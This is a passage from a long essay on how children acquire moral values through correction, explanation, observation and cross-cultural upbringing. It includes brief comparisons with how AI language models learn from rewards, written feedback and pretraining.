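The CHILDES figures allow a rough estimate of how many moral words adults say to a child in a year. In the 2024 study, about 31 in every 1,000 sentences contained a word from the dictionary. Utterances average 3.7 words in Kempe and colleagues' totals for ordinary conversations with children learning one language, so 1,000 utterances contain about 3,700 words. If each of the 31 sentences contains one dictionary word, about 8 in every 1,000 words are dictionary words.

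The families Hart and Risley studied spoke 3.2 million to 11.2 million words a year to a child. If 8 of every 1,000 words were in the moral dictionary, the child would hear 26,000 to 90,000 of them a year, or roughly 70 to 245 a day. This estimate assumes that caregivers use moral words at the same rate as caregivers and children combined, and that sentences in the English transcripts are about as long as those in the rest of CHILDES.

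Far fewer of these words are used to judge what somebody did. Ramezani and colleagues print ten caregiver sentences that people largely agreed were moral, one for each side of the five moral pairs. In about half, the caregiver is plausibly judging conduct, as in "why do you choose to be disobedient". The others include "you have your own body" and the one about the trash. Half is almost certainly too high for dictionary words in general, because these ten sentences had already been judged morally relevant and because "help", one of the most common words, appears mostly in requests and offers. One in ten seems a more reasonable guess.

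| | At 3.2 million words a year | At 11.2 million words a year |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the moral dictionary | 26,000 | 90,000 |
| Evaluations of conduct, if half qualify | 13,000 | 45,000 |
| Evaluations of conduct, if one in ten qualifies | 2,600 | 9,000 |

The bottom row comes to between 7 and 25 evaluations a day. Many of these will be about a sibling, a neighbour or a character in a story, so the number that are feedback to the child must be smaller.

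But parents can also correct a child without using a moral word. A search for dictionary words could easily miss the moral feedback in a mother's "no, gentle" or "don't hit." At Isarowong's rate of 2.2 moral messages an hour, a child would get 7 in a little more than three hours.

Counting every sentence that the language model labelled as moral would instead give too high an estimate. The model labelled about 200,000 sentences with no dictionary word as moral, a fifth of the whole collection. Even at Hart and Risley's lowest word total, spread over a 14-hour day, that share would mean about 30 moral sentences an hour. Isarowong's count of all messages, moral or not, was only 37 an hour.

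## Explanations compared with bare approval and disapproval

A count of corrections gives "No!" the same weight as "Don't pull her hair, it hurts her", but a child can learn far more from the second, which names the act, the victim and the reason. Psychologists use the term "induction" for discipline that explains how an act affects other people. They contrast it with "power assertion", in which a parent relies on commands, force, threats or loss of privileges. If parents usually give reasons, children might learn a lot from a few corrections.

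### What a child can learn from "No!"

Suppose a girl called Nina shouts, knocks over a chair and pulls her cousin's hair, and her mother says "No!" Nina has to work out whether her mother minds the shouting, the chair or the hair. Even if she guesses that it was the hair, she doesn't know whether she may pull her brother's hair or pinch her cousin.

In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A signal with only two possible values, such as "No!" and silence, carries at most one bit on average, enough to halve the number of possibilities. If Nina began with 16 equally plausible rules, she would need at least four such signals on average to find the right one, and four would be enough only if each one ruled out half the remaining rules. Real corrections are less efficient. If her mother objects to one act in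 20, Nina mostly gets the silence she expected and learns less than a third of a bit per act on average.

A child who hears "Don't pull her hair, it hurts her" could understand at once why pulling hair is wrong. The same reason also gives the child grounds not to bite a brother or step on the dog's tail, even if nobody has corrected those acts yet.

This comparison slightly understates what Nina can learn from "No!", since she can usually also see her cousin crying and is unlikely to think the rule is about dinner time. The explanation also helps only a child who knows what "hurts" means and minds hurting people. It can also mislead her, because a child who learns that actions are wrong when they hurt might conclude that vaccinations are wrong, or that it is fine to take a toy from a cousin who never notices.

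### How a reason could become a child's own

Hoffman's theory of induction is meant to explain how a child goes from knowing why hair-pulling is wrong to wanting to avoid it. According to *Parental Discipline, Child Inhibitory Control and Prosocial Behaviors* (Yavuz, Dys and Malti, 2022), Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein distinguished three kinds of discipline in 1967: induction, power assertion and love withdrawal, in which a parent turns cold towards the child. Hoffman came to think that induction works best because it makes use of the child's empathy.

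A boy who has just hit his brother won't listen to an explanation unless his father puts some pressure on him to stop. If the father shouts or threatens too much, though, the boy will think about his own fear or anger instead of his brother. Once the boy is listening, his father points out that his brother is crying, and the boy feels some of that distress himself. The father also makes it clear that the boy made his brother cry, which turns the boy's empathy into guilt.

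Hoffman proposes that, in the last step, the boy remembers the reason and the feeling of guilt but gradually forgets that they came from his father. The next time he is about to hit someone, the thought that it will hurt them seems to be his own. For Hoffman, the moral question is whether a child avoids doing harm, or at least feels guilty and makes amends, even when no one is watching. A child who supplies his own reasons can do this without further correction.

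Freud also believed that children absorb their parents' prohibitions, but *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* points out that Freudian theory pays little attention to the parents' active role in discipline. Hoffman's theory is easier to test because it is more specific about what parents should do. Its claim that children forget where they learned a reason is still hard to check, because a child who can't remember learning it may have worked it out himself.

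Guilt can also do damage. According to *How parents leverage guilt and pride*, parents who make adolescents feel guilty tend to have worse relationships with them, in both Eastern and Western cultures. Fung and Lau linked guilt induction to feelings of parental rejection in both European-American and Hong Kong Chinese families, more strongly in the European-American ones. Hoffman had in mind guilt about a particular harm, which a child can address by comforting the victim. A parent who says "after all I've done for you" is using guilt to get her own way. These two uses of guilt can be hard to tell apart, especially when the parent is the person the child has hurt.

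### Hearing the reason and accepting it

Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, argue that a parent's choice between reasoning and power assertion only partly explains whether a child internalizes a value. In their account, the child must perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. Children are more likely to accept the message if they think the parent's response was appropriate, if they want to agree with the parent, and if they feel they came up with the value themselves.

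An explanation can fail because the child doesn't understand it or doesn't accept it. A tired two-year-old may notice only that her mother is cross. A nine-year-old may understand that he hurt his sister but reject the message because she hit him first and got away with it. A bare "No!" can succeed if the child already knows the reason and trusts the person saying it. Grusec and Goodnow therefore consider the misdeed, the child and the parent as well as the discipline technique.

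Their account implies that a count of the explanations parents give is an upper limit on the number children take in and accept. It also allows that a good upbringing can lead children to disagree with their parents. Grusec and Goodnow list goals parents can have besides passing on their values, including maintaining the child's self-esteem and enabling the child to move beyond the parent's position. For example, a daughter might accept her father's reasons for being fair and use them to reject his prejudices.

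### How often parents explain

In Dahl's home observations, mothers gave an explanation in 41% of the situations where they corrected their toddler. They did so about equally often whether the child had hurt someone, done something dangerous or made a mess. When they explained a moral correction, they mentioned harm to another person 63% of the time (for example, "That'll hurt your sister").

The 41% figure is generous, because Dahl's coders counted any statement of why the behaviour was wrong as an explanation. Of the moral situations with an explanation, 13% included an evaluation such as "That's not very nice", 11% a general rule and 9% a sanction, such as the threat of a time-out. The threat of a time-out gives a child a reason to stop, but not a moral one. None of the mothers' explanations in moral situations mentioned the victim's feelings or wishes, other than pain or harm.

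Explanations that mention harm to others are rare in absolute terms. If mothers gave explanations in 41% of Dahl's 120 moral situations and mentioned harm to others in 63% of those, toddlers heard such a reason about 31 times in 180 hours, or about once every six hours.

However, when a toddler heard one of these reasons, the matter was moral nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 8% when the toddler heard only a direct command. Coders sometimes relied on the mother's account of her concern to classify the situation, which somewhat exaggerates the difference, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause.

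Toddlers may not understand explanations. Dahl (2014), in *Mothers' Orientations to Infants' Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions*, doubts that infants and young toddlers can distinguish "you hurt your sister" from a complaint about spilled milk. Dahl also cites research in which children early in their second year understood only 30% to 40% of requests for objects, and an explanation is harder to follow than a request. Many of the explanations in the home observations may therefore have taught the 14-month-olds little, except as practice for both speaker and child.

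### Tone of voice, and silence

A child who can't follow a parent's words can still hear the tone. Dahl and colleagues analysed mothers' voices in everyday prohibitions and in ones the researchers prompted. Mothers were most likely to sound stern when their child had harmed someone and most likely to sound fearful when the child was in danger. They tended to sound playful or loving when the problem was mess or inconvenience. In separate interviews, 60 mothers reported feeling the most anger over harm to others and the most fear over danger to the child.

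Tone doesn't reliably show a child which kind of situation he is in, because mothers sounded mildly angry equally often in all three. A child also learns much less from tone than from a reason. A toddler who hears a stern voice after biting his father can learn that biting is serious, but not that it is wrong because it hurts, so the voice gives him no reason to think kicking is wrong too.

Children might also learn from whether a parent responds at all. Dahl and colleagues found that mothers responded to 85% of moral transgressions, 62% of transgressions involving danger and 46% of those involving inconvenience. A toddler who noticed this pattern could infer that hitting someone is more serious than spilling something.

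The home observations suggest a less consistent response to hitting. Observers logged 172 occasions when a toddler used force on somebody, and the mother intervened in 94 of them, or 55%. Some of the others were accidents, and sometimes the mother was in another room. A toddler can't easily tell from his mother's silence whether she approves of what he did or was just out of earshot. If he already understood a reason not to hit, it would still apply when she said nothing.

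### Whether explaining makes children kinder

Several older studies found what Hoffman's theory predicts. Hoffman and Saltzstein (1967) studied seventh-graders (about age 12) and found that middle-class children whose mothers used more induction and less power assertion scored higher on measures of moral development, such as guilt and consideration for others. They found few such links among working-class children, which is hard to explain if induction works through empathy that all children have.

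Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow and King (1979), in *Child Rearing and Children's Prosocial Initiations toward Victims of Distress*, studied how much younger children responded to distress they had caused and distress they had only witnessed. Children with more empathic mothers were more likely to help and to make amends. This fits Hoffman's theory, but it doesn't show that the mothers' explanations were the cause, because empathic mothering involves more than explaining.

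Krevans and Gibbs (1996) tested Hoffman's claim that induction makes children more helpful by making them more empathic. They found that children whose parents favoured induction over power assertion were more empathic and more helpful, and that the difference in empathy could account for the difference in helpfulness. They also suggested that a parent's expression of disappointment may be a distinct kind of discipline.

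Yavuz and colleagues studied 301 Canadian children aged 4, 6 and 8. Children whose caregivers used more induction or expressed more disappointment tended to be more sympathetic, and more sympathetic children behaved better towards others. Disappointment was linked to sympathy only in the 6- and 8-year-olds, perhaps because 4-year-olds don't yet understand what "I expected better of you" has to do with other people's feelings. Children with more self-control were also kinder, whatever their caregivers did, so some of the apparent effect of good discipline may be due to the child's temperament.

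Recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find weak links between parenting and children's prosocial behaviour, such as helping, sharing and comforting. *Parenting and prosocial behaviors* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.174 for authoritative parenting, which combines warmth and firm rules with reasoning, and -0.107 for authoritarian parenting, which demands obedience. *Maternal and Paternal Parenting and Child Prosocial Behavior*, by van der Storm, van Lissa and colleagues, pooled 29 studies and found correlations of 0.12 for mothers' parenting and 0.10 for fathers', each adjusted for the other parent.

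Correlations this small mean that differences in parenting are associated with only 1% to 3% of the variation in how kind children are. The correlations cover whole styles of parenting, so they don't estimate the effect of explaining, and a parent can be warm and firm without giving many reasons. Poor measurement probably makes the links look weaker than they are. Authoritative parenting was associated with more sharing and more prosocial behaviour in general, but with *less* altruistic behaviour. This is a bigger problem for the optimistic reading, because altruism is the type of kindness that should depend most on values a child has made their own.

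### Children who are easier to reason with

As with corrections, part of these correlations could come from the child's effect on the parent, or from the genes they share. A mother can reason with a calm boy who looks sorry, but she may have to drag a furious one off his brother.

For *Caregivers' Everyday Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children's Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development*, Essler and Paulus had 220 mothers of children aged 5 to 46 months report, on nine evenings, the child's most serious moral transgression of the day and how they had responded to it. Five months later, 72 of the mothers described their child's behaviour. Children whose mothers had reasoned with them more were less aggressive, shared more and comforted others more. For each extra point a mother scored on a five-point scale of reasoning, her child scored about 0.4 points higher on a four-point scale of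 comforting. Reasoning did not predict how much children helped or how defiant they were.

The order of events makes it less likely that the later behaviour caused the earlier reasoning, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Essler and Paulus's analysis of later behaviour did not adjust for the children's initial behaviour or age. Mothers reasoned more with older children, and a four-year-old is likely to comfort people more than a one-year-old does, so age alone could have produced some of the link. The same mothers also supplied both sets of reports.

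The study also doesn't neatly separate explanations from commands. Essler and Paulus grouped the mothers' responses into two scales according to which ones tended to go together. The reasoning scale included "You are not allowed to do that!" along with questions about the child's motive and the victim's feelings. The other scale included "That hurts!", which is close to the core of induction, along with "No!" and "Give that back!" Mothers who scored higher on that second scale also had children who shared more. So the results suggest that talking to a child about a transgression may help, but they aren't good evidence that explanations work and commands don't.

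Mothers also reported what their child did next. After a mother reasoned with a child, the odds that the child made amends, offered an excuse or criticised their own behaviour were about 2.7 times as high. After a reprimand, the odds that the child cried or looked distressed were about 3.6 times as high. Here too, mothers may reason mainly with children who already look sorry. The first result also includes excuses, which don't show much moral progress.

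The 1995 review *Disciplining young children* is more pessimistic. It examined studies that directly tested whether adults' explanations and instructions change what young children do, and concluded that in most circumstances they do not change problem behaviour. This conflicts with Hoffman's theory less than it seems to, because an explanation could fail to stop a tantrum today and still contribute to a child's conscience years later. But the evidence for that later effect is only correlational.

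Experiments on moral judgment give firmer evidence that words can teach, since the researchers decide what each child hears. In *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) told 7-year-olds about unfamiliar acts that seemed harmless. Children who heard adults' testimony about disgust or anger became more likely to call the acts wrong. They had not done the acts or been corrected for them, so a little talk was enough to create a new moral judgment.

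This result gives some support to the view that children can learn values from few signals. But the children learned to object morally to acts with no apparent victim, and adults who can teach a child in one sentence that hair-pulling is wrong can teach a prejudice just as quickly. The experiment also measured only what the children said about the acts, not what they did.

### Written reasons in AI training

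An AI model that learns from a scalar reward is in much the same position as Nina in the kitchen. A score can carry more than one bit of information (a scale with eight equally likely values carries three), but when a long answer gets a low score, the model can't tell from the score whether the fault was a false claim, a rude remark or a missing step. A written critique can identify the fault, and a written principle can cover answers that nobody has scored.

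In *GEPA*, Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of feedback in language models. With written feedback, a model reads a record of its attempts at a task, describes in words what went wrong, and rewrites its own instructions. The alternative was a common form of reinforcement learning, which uses scores to adjust the numbers inside the model. The method with written feedback did up to 20% better and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts.

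The tasks, such as answering questions that require several documents, were not moral ones, and the two methods differed in more than the feedback. *GEPA* changes a model's instructions but not the model itself, so deleting the instructions removes the lesson. The child in Hoffman's theory keeps the lesson even after forgetting who taught it.

Some developers also train models on stated principles, which is closer to what Hoffman had in mind. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic gives reasons for much of what it asks of them, hoping that a model that understands the reasons will handle new situations better than one that has only learned rules. Grusec and Goodnow's distinction between perceiving a message and accepting it also applies here, because a model can explain a principle correctly and still not act on it. In OpenAI's experiment with documents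 about aligned behaviour, the documents made no difference on the more realistic tests, which suggests that good written material doesn't guarantee good conduct.

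## Learning right and wrong by watching others

A child can also learn rules by watching others, without being corrected or given an explanation, so a count of the corrections she receives would miss some of what she learns. Suppose Maya, who is three, watches her older brother Ben at breakfast. He passes the jam to their grandmother, and a minute later Maya copies him. When their father scolds Ben for kicking the dog, Maya decides not to try it herself. When Ben puts his bowl in the sink, Maya concludes that everyone is supposed to, so she tells off a visiting cousin who leaves his on the table.

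In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) argued that people learn most of their behaviour from example. If children learned only from rewards and punishments, they would have to do each good act by chance before anyone could reward it. Bandura found it hard to imagine a culture passing on its language, customs and religion that way.

Bandura divided learning by observation into four steps. The child has to notice what the other person does, remember it, be able to do it, and have some reason to do it. A child who is looking at her toast won't learn from someone else's good manners. What children can notice depends largely on the company they keep, and Bandura contrasts the chances to learn aggression in a delinquent gang with those among Quakers. The fourth step is the hardest for moral learning, because a child can know how to be kind and see no reason to do it.

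### The adult who hit the doll

Bandura's best-known experiments used a Bobo doll, an inflatable toy that rights itself when knocked over. In the first, published in 1961, 24 of 72 nursery-school children watched an adult punch the doll and hit it with a mallet. Another 24 watched an adult play quietly, and the rest saw no adult. The children who had watched the attack were more likely to attack the doll later.

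In a 1965 experiment, Bandura showed 33 boys and 33 girls an adult attacking a doll. One group then saw a second adult reward the attacker with praise and sweets, another saw the second adult scold and hit the attacker, and a third saw no consequence. Each child then spent 10 minutes in a room with a doll. Children who had seen the punishment, especially the girls, copied fewer of the attacks. Those who had seen no consequence copied about as many as those who had seen the reward.

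The experimenters then offered juice and stickers for every act a child could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, a university teaching page, draws the usual conclusion that all the children had learned the attacks and the punishment had only stopped some of them from copying them. Earlier theorists had thought that children learn to copy an act only if somebody rewards them for it. Bandura also describes an experiment in which children watched a television in a darkened room and learned equally well whether or not the experimenters had promised a reward for accurate copying.

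The group that saw no consequence may be the most relevant to ordinary childhoods. Ross and Martin found that parents respond to only about half of the physical attacks between siblings, so a watching child often sees an attacker go unpunished. If the 1965 result applies at home, seeing this could encourage her nearly as much as seeing someone praise him. The deterred children hadn't acquired much of a conscience, since they readily attacked the doll once they were given juice for doing so.

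However, the children may not have seen hitting the doll as wrong. A Bobo doll is made to be knocked over and can't be hurt, so some may have thought the adult was showing them how to play with it. When researchers repeated the experiment in 1990, children who had never come across a Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to copy the adult as those who had. The original tests also took place soon after the children watched the adult, so the results don't show whether the effect lasted.

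A child's own experience can also outweigh what she sees happen to others. In a later experiment, 48 preschoolers watched a model earn rewards for certain choices, but didn't copy those choices when their own experience of what earned rewards had been different. If Maya has often kicked the dog without getting into trouble, she may not learn much from seeing Ben scolded for it.

### Overhearing a correction

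Children can learn from corrections they overhear being given to others. If two siblings hit each other equally often, each could see about as many responses to the other's hitting as to their own. The ratio is much higher at school, where the average pupil in a class of 25 could overhear 24 reprimands of classmates for every one they receive.

Very young children seem interested in other people's trouble. The psychologist Judy Dunn observed young siblings at home in England and found that toddlers paid close attention to disputes between their mother and an older sibling, and sometimes joined in.

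An onlooker may even learn more than the child in trouble. Ben may be too upset to take in a reason, as Hoffman warned, while Maya can listen calmly when her father says, "The dog felt that." But if she didn't see the kick, she learns only that her father is cross with Ben. She could also learn to kick the dog only when her father is out of the room.

Head-mounted cameras could help researchers count how often a child sees one person help, hurt or scold another. In the SAYCam project, three children wore such a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Researchers have used the footage mainly to study how children learn to see and speak, but they could also search it for these events.

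### What adults do and what they say

In the 1960s, psychologists began to test whether children copy generosity as well as aggression. In *Observation and Rehearsal as Determinants of Prosocial Behavior*, Rosenhan and White (1966) had fourth- and fifth-graders play a bowling game, once with an adult and once without. Whenever the adult won gift certificates, he or she gave half to charity. Children who had not seen an adult give donated nothing when they were alone. Some of those who had seen the adult give did donate, but most of them had already given while the adult was there.

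Children may learn less about giving from watching than from practising. In *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, White (1967) compared children who only watched an adult give with children who also gave in the adult's presence, by choice or because they had to. White measured how much the children gave in private, immediately and several days later. Those who had only watched did not give significantly more, and White concluded that observation isn't enough when a child has to give up something he really wants.

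Other experiments compared the influence of what adults do with that of what they say. In experiments by James Bryan and Nancy Walbek (1970), children saw an adult either give away or keep winnings, and heard the adult preach either generosity or greed. The adult's actions influenced how much the children gave, but the preaching had little effect. Philippe Rushton (1975) ran a similar experiment with children aged 7 to 11. Those who had seen a selfish adult gave less, and the adult's example still made a difference two months later. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than most laboratory studies offer, though two months is a short part of a childhood.

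These results are discouraging for parents who preach sharing but don't share, although words did have an effect in some experiments. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) had an adult teach children either a strict or a lenient standard for rewarding themselves, and then follow either the same standard or the other one. Children kept to the strict standard best when the adult had both taught it and followed it. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, Eisenberg and Geisheker found that children gave more after preaching that appealed to their empathy. This fits Hoffman's theory of induction and suggests that preaching may have failed in some earlier experiments because it was the wrong kind.

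Not every experiment found an effect. In one with 54 kindergartners and 54 sixth-graders, neither the adult's behaviour nor exhortations significantly affected how much the children gave.

### Copying a stingy parent

The adults in the early experiments were usually strangers. Blake, Corbit and colleagues (2016), in *Give as I give*, instead studied children aged 3 to 8 with their own parents, testing 163 pairs in Boston and 154 in villages in southern India. The experimenters privately asked some parents to give away nine of their ten sweets while the child watched, and others to give away only one. A third group of parents chose behind a screen. Each child then divided ten sweets behind the screen, where nobody could see.

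In both India and Boston, children gave less after seeing a stingy parent. Seeing a generous parent made a difference only in India, where 43% of the children who had seen one gave away more than half their sweets, compared with 7% of those who had seen no example. In Boston, the figures were 7% for children who had seen a generous parent and 8% for those who had seen no example. Yet 83% of the Boston parents believed that children learn to share from their parents.

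Children in the two places were about equally generous when they had seen no example, so the Indian children weren't simply more giving. Blake and colleagues suggest that Indian villagers put more emphasis on obeying elders, and that American children treat an equal split as the most anyone should give. They also point out that in earlier American experiments, children gave more than half if the adult said they should or if someone praised the adult for doing so. American children may need to hear that a very generous act is expected of them before they copy it, but they can follow a selfish example without encouragement. The youngest Indian children, aged 3 and 4, didn't follow either example.

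Evidence from ordinary homes gives even less support to the idea that children learn from example. In *Raising Charitable Children*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used surveys of a nationally representative sample of American families. They compared the same children at different times, and siblings with each other, to separate the effect of what parents did from the effect of having a generous family. They estimate that talking to children about giving raises children's chance of giving to charity by at least 13 percentage points. They found no evidence that parents' own giving affected whether children gave, except among girls who weren't African American.

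This is nearly the reverse of Bryan and Walbek's result. The estimate is less secure than one from a good experiment because it depends on assumptions about how parents respond as a child becomes more or less generous. But one simple explanation for the difference is that a child in a laboratory can hardly miss an adult putting money in a box, whereas a child has nothing to watch when a parent gives by bank transfer. Parents who want to set an example may have to tell their children that they give.

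### From one act to a rule

Three-year-olds can treat something they have seen once as a rule for everybody. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had children watch an adult perform unfamiliar actions without saying how they should be done. The children still thought there was a right and a wrong way to do them if the adult seemed familiar with the actions.

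In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello, 2016), an adult performed an action once and gave no sign, in words or behaviour, that a rule applied. Three-year-olds still inferred one, and some objected when someone else then acted differently. The researchers call children of this age "promiscuous normativists" and think they have a natural tendency "to go from is to ought". According to Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, seeing someone act on purpose can be enough for a child to infer a rule.

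This may begin much earlier. In *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) taught infants a simple game-like action and found that they would correct another person who did it differently. The infants had learned the action directly from an adult, so this is weaker evidence that they could learn a rule by watching.

After one silent demonstration, children in these experiments enforced on others a rule that didn't exist. The adult had only done something with an object, and the children wrongly concluded that everyone had to do the same. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that children need few signals. A learner that treats every deliberate act as a rule will learn the real rules quickly, but it will also learn many false ones and need corrections, or many more observations, to get rid of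 them.

Preschoolers are similarly uncritical when they copy. Blake and colleagues cite experiments in which children who watched an adult open a puzzle box also copied steps that obviously did nothing to open it. Copying this way works well for learning a family's table manners, which often have no obvious purpose, but poorly for learning which rules are moral, because watching someone do something doesn't show whether doing it differently would matter. A child who assumes that whatever people do is right could also see the biggest child on a playground take the spade and conclude that the biggest child is entitled to it.

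Children also break rules they have learned. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, found that children aged 3 to 8 readily said they should share equally, but often didn't when they had the chance. Watching others can probably explain much of what these children knew about sharing, but it explains less easily why the older ones were more willing to share equally.

### How far observation resembles pretraining

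A language model in pretraining also learns about human conduct before anyone rates its own behavior. Both children and models have a large amount of material to learn from. A child who is awake for 14 hours a day has had about 25,000 waking hours by her fifth birthday, and other people are around for most of them. Most of what she sees concerns what other people do, and nobody labels most of it as right or wrong. A model can read about a theft and what happened to the thief afterwards, which is something like a child watching another child get scolded.

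The children in Bandura's experiment learned the attacks whatever happened to the adult, and the offer of juice and stickers then affected how many they performed. This suggests a closer parallel with AI training. A pretrained model has learned to write both threats and apologies, and developers use preference comparisons and rewards to make it write fewer threats and more apologies. A child or model that behaves well may still be able to behave badly.

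If this is right, a few corrections may be enough for a child because they only have to encourage some of the conduct she already knows about, not teach her what kindness is. Her values could still be very complicated, because she would have learned most of the detail by watching others.

The analogy is weaker for the learner's own actions. A model in pretraining can't affect the text it learns from, whereas Maya can pull the dog's tail and see what the dog does. She can also follow Ben into the garden to find out what he is up to, so she partly chooses her own lessons.

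Maya also wants the jam herself, and everything she learns about sharing has to compete with that desire, which is why so many children in Smith and colleagues' study could state the rule but didn't follow it. A model in pretraining, by contrast, gives up nothing when it predicts that a character will share the jam.

Finally, Maya learns from a few people, while a model learns from millions of writers and so is less likely to mistake one person's habit for a general rule of conduct. But Maya depends on the people around her for food and comfort, which gives her a reason to care what they think that a model lacks during pretraining. Her father's example could therefore influence her far more than a stranger's. She still may not follow it, since the children in Boston copied their parents' stinginess but not their generosity.

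## Societies that give children little moral instruction

Most counts of correction and praise come from American and British homes and schools, where adults talk to children a lot. Anthropologists have described societies where adults talk to children far less and hardly ever teach them formally. Studying these societies can show whether children need moral feedback, but only if children there receive little of it, and researchers have seldom counted how much they receive.

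The anthropologist David Lancy, who has compiled accounts of childhood from several hundred societies, makes the broadest case that adults needn't teach. The publisher's description of his *Learning Without Lessons* lists verbal instruction and praise, along with classrooms, lessons and tests, as rare or absent in small preindustrial communities. Children there learn mainly by watching adults and joining in their work. In an earlier review, Lancy concluded that teaching had "largely been superfluous" in passing on culture.

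Children who receive little moral instruction can still get moral feedback from people who aren't trying to teach them. A father who never teaches his son about fairness may still growl when the boy grabs a cousin's food.

### What Aka infants get told off for

The Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, value autonomy so highly that they avoid telling others, including children, what to do. For *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) filmed ten Aka infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each. They saw 27 instances of negative feedback in 10.1 hours, or 2.7 an hour. Usually somebody made a displeased sound or moved the infant's body. The offenses included hitting other children, taking too much food, and being careless with a newborn or a pot.

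In 13 of the 27 cases, negative feedback was the only kind of teaching used, generally after an infant hit or pushed somebody. Aka infants therefore got about one correction an hour for using force, while the American toddlers in Dahl's study got 0.67 an hour for harming others. Ten hours of film is too little to show that the Aka rate is higher, and Dahl counted only corrections by mothers, whereas Aka mothers gave only 9 of the 27 corrections. Still, these figures don't suggest that Aka one-year-olds get less moral correction than American ones.

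Aka infants do seem to get less correction about other things. If we add the 13 times someone steered an infant away from something dangerous or inappropriate, the total is at most 4 corrections an hour, compared with 10.3 in Dahl's American families. One likely reason is that Aka adults let infants play with knives and machetes, and sometimes give them these tools, while more than a third of the American corrections were about the child's own safety. An Aka infant who hears a displeased noise may therefore have a better chance than an American infant of guessing that it's about another person.

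The bigger contrast is in what adults say. Hewlett and Roulette recorded only six verbal explanations, all about digging up roots and building fires. The mothers in Dahl's study explained about four corrections an hour. The Aka infants received positive feedback 12 times, for dancing, singing and training a dog, but not for kindness. Yet Aka adults share with everyone in camp every day, giving away 50% to 80% of the food they acquire. This suggests that people can become very generous without the thanks and praise that American parents give helpful toddlers.

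The evidence on explanations of harm is much weaker. Even if Aka adults mentioned harm to others as often as Dahl's mothers did, about once every six hours, there would be about a one-in-six chance that ten hours of film contained no example. Aka adults may also explain more once children are old enough to understand.

Aka infants received some training in generosity that involved few words. On 14 occasions, a caregiver gave an infant a task, such as carrying food or a bowl to someone across the camp. If practice teaches giving better than watching does, as White concluded, these errands might matter more than they appear to.

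### Whether teaching is really rare

Hewlett and Roulette mainly wanted to answer researchers like Lancy, and by their count teaching is common. The infants in their study experienced 11.2 episodes an hour. They define teaching as changing one's own behavior to help somebody else learn, which includes handing a child a digging stick and watching what happens. Lancy means something closer to schooling, with dedicated adults who adapt their instruction to the student. Davis and colleagues (2021) also attribute part of the long-running dispute to how strictly scholars define teaching.

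The dispute is also about how much teaching ethnographers notice. Almost half of the Aka episodes lasted less than three seconds, and an anthropologist taking notes on a whole camp could easily miss them. Hewlett had watched Aka parents teach infants to use axes 40 years earlier, but still hadn't realized how often they taught. This weakens any argument that teaching must be rare because ethnographers don't mention it. Moral correction would be easy to miss for the same reason, since a grunt at a child who has hit someone is just as brief.

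Other research supports Lancy's critics. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review, concludes that teaching plays a role if commands, demonstrations and feedback count as teaching. It describes research by Adam Boyette, who compared the Aka with their farming neighbors, the Ngandu. Both groups instructed children directly, the Ngandu significantly more often, and both taught mostly by command. *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill* reports that researchers who gave cameras to BaYaka hunters in the Republic of the Congo counted 519 teaching episodes in 68 hours. Direct instruction was the most common kind. But the researchers had invited experienced hunters to go out with pupils, so the rate of nearly 8 an hour doesn't describe an ordinary day.

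Hewlett and Roulette acknowledge that they filmed when adults were relaxing in camp and had time for infants. They also cite research suggesting that teaching falls to two or three episodes a day as children grow up, and they regard watching, taking part and practising as at least as important. Boyette and Hewlett argue that foragers' emphasis on autonomy and equality changes how they teach. Together, the evidence suggests that lessons and long explanations are rare, as Lancy says, but that very young forager children get frequent, brief guidance.

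Morality may well be one of the few things foragers teach deliberately. In *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Social and Gender Norms?*, Lew-Levy, Lavi and colleagues (2017) reviewed 77 publications on how forager children learn to share, cooperate and respect each other's autonomy. The publications suggest that adults actively teach sharing in infancy, and that children then move into a playgroup. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* cites reviews that found teaching mostly in areas that are hard to learn by watching, including ritual, sharing and cooperation.

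### Loaded questions and playgroups

A count of reprimands would leave out almost all of the moral teaching that the anthropologist Jean Briggs described among Inuit families in the Canadian Arctic. Briggs lived with these families and reported in *Never in Anger* (1970) that adults regarded anger as childish and hardly ever lost their temper, least of all with small children. But they also confronted children with alarming questions in a playful voice, such as "Why don't you kill your baby brother?", which appears in *Inuit Morality Play* (1998), her book about a three-year-old girl.

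A child who is jealous of a new baby can't easily shrug off an adult's question about killing him. If she takes it seriously, she has to think about what killing him would mean and notice that she also loves him. The adults don't tell her the right answer, though she can learn something from their laughter or mock surprise. The question is moral input rather than feedback, because adults may ask it even if she has done nothing to the baby. Briggs's account of how these dramas work is detailed and persuasive, but she doesn't say how many a child goes through in a week.

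Correction can also come from other children. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, adults don't see themselves as children's main teachers, whereas BaYaka adults see teaching as an important part of parenting. According to *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers*, children in both societies spend much of their time in mixed-age playgroups, where they often correct each other. *Where innovations flourish* reports that other children did about 75% of the teaching observed among Hadza and BaYaka aged 3 to 18, even though adults could see or hear the children well over half the time.

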